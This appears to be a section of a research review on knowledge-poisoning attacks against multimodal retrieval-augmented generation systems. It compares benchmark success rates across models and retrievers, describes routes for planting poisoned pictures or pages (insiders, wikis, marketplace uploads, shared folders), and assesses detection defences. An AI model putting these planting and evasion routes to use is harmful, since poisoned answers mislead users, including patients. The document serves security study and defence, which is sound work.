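Most of the multimodal experiments score a single reply to a single question. People often talk to an assistant over several turns, and a system may use the earlier ones to rewrite the latest question before it searches. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* simulated this by splitting each target question into a series of smaller ones. The attacks became less effective. The researchers attribute this to the rewriting, because they had prepared the poison for the original wording. Simple paraphrasing barely weakened the attacks on multimodal systems, so a rewrite that brings in the rest of the conversation may change the search more than a paraphrase.

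Some systems retrieve material only when the model seems to need it. One such design, FLARE, was strongly robust in the benchmark because it often skipped the search and so avoided the poisoned material. This helps mainly with questions the model can answer from memory. It would help less with questions about a private document or a new product, which would require a search.

### Newer models and access to them

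Success rates from older models may not carry over to newer ones. RAG Security Bench obtained lower rates for PoisonedRAG than the original study reported, probably because it used a different language model. The original model, PaLM 2, is no longer available. Two other attacks, BadRAG and Phantom, also fell well short of their published results.

Newer models are still vulnerable to false pictures. When Liang and colleagues gave the poisoned picture directly to their six generators, the models gave the attacker's answer between 68.1% and 73.1% of the time. They also checked their opening example on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the text benchmark, Claude resisted poisoning much better than the other models, particularly when the attacker was aiming for a specific answer. With edited pictures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's answer 69.5% of the time, almost exactly the average for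 the six. A model that resists false text may therefore not resist false pictures, though the two tests used different attacks and probably different versions of Claude.

The attacks that tune pixels to control a reply apply to fewer systems, because the attacker needs access to the generator's internals. Shereen and colleagues defend the assumption that attackers have this access by pointing to insiders, the many good models that anyone can download, and techniques that identify a model from its output. But identifying a commercial model doesn't reveal its internals, so an outsider could not compute the same perturbation for a system whose generator is available only through its maker's service.

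Retrievers are easier to obtain. The version of CLIP in their study had 7.2 million downloads in the month before 16 October 2025, though this doesn't show how many people used it to search a knowledge base. For document search, the study covered retrievers close to the best available in May 2025. GME and ColPali, which resisted the global attack much better, ranked 30th and 37th on a public leaderboard for document retrieval that month, but their scores were only 3.2% and 6.2% below the best.

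### How an outsider's entry could get in

Shereen and colleagues describe two routes into a knowledge base. An insider may have permission to add or change company documents, and an outsider may publish a poisoned page or picture on a public site, such as Wikipedia, from which the system collects material. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also assumes the second route, citing *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, a 2024 study by Carlini and colleagues, as support. That study concerns the data used to train models, so it is indirect evidence about retrieval systems. Neither Shereen and colleagues nor the benchmark tested either route on a live knowledge base.

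The obstacles to planting false content depend on the source. On a wiki, other editors may undo a false change before the system copies the page. If the system copies the page first, the false version can stay in the knowledge base until the operator updates the copy, even if the wiki has since been corrected. An attacker who owns a website doesn't face other editors, but a system that collects only from approved sites would never fetch the page.

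A marketplace seller has an easier task, because sellers can already upload pictures and descriptions. This access suits a local attack on questions about the seller's own goods. In a shared company folder, anyone with permission to save files can add an entry, but an outsider would need an employee to save a poisoned file, such as a supplier's brochure. A system that stores pages as images would then index the poisoned page with the rest.

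An attacker who gets a picture into a system's knowledge base may not control its caption. Liang and colleagues modelled their systems on published developer guides, including one from LangChain and a Gemini Pro tutorial, and these systems caption pictures using a prompt that follows the tutorial's. Against a system built that way, Ha and colleagues' local attack would have to rely on its generated picture alone, and they did not test the picture without an attacker-written caption.

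The operator can also screen entries as they arrive. Liang and colleagues tested two checks on 180 of their edited pictures. TruFor, an image forgery detector, blocked 3.89% of them. The second check ran captions that GPT-5.4 had written for the pictures through OpenAI Guardrails, a commercial safety tool, and then through a model that looked up the claims on the web. It blocked 22.78%. The same check blocked every sampled entry made with PoisonedEye's method, which relies on written instructions, and frequently blocked the false texts of PoisonedRAG and of Ha and colleagues' attack.

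This result is more encouraging than Ha and colleagues' tests, in which a filter for mismatched pictures and captions caught none of the poisoned entries. A fact-checker compares a caption with outside sources, so it can reject a false caption even if it matches its picture. It can't do so when no outside source exists, as with the colours of a small seller's chair. Liang and colleagues report how many poisoned entries the checks blocked but not how many genuine ones, so it is unclear how much genuine content an operator would lose.

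The published success rates were all measured with the attacker's pictures already in the knowledge base. If only half of the pictures got in and stayed there until somebody asked the relevant question, a success rate of 60% would fall to 30%. The attacker could make up for this by submitting more pictures, but that would increase the risk of discovery.

### Is a poisoned system worse than no retrieval?

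An operator who suspects poisoning could switch retrieval off. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, GPT-4o did better on average on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays with a poisoned knowledge base than with none. On the paper's scale, where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, it scored 67.4 on IU-XRay without retrieval and 77.9 with a poisoned knowledge base and CLIP as the retriever. On MIMIC-CXR, the scores were 24.0 and 36.8, respectively.

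Those averages include many questions for which the system never retrieved a poisoned report. On the IU-XRay questions for which it did, GPT-4o scored 61.5 in the tests with SigLIP, below its overall score without retrieval. Those questions may also have been harder, but the comparison suggests that retrieval could leave some patients worse off even when the system's overall accuracy looks good.
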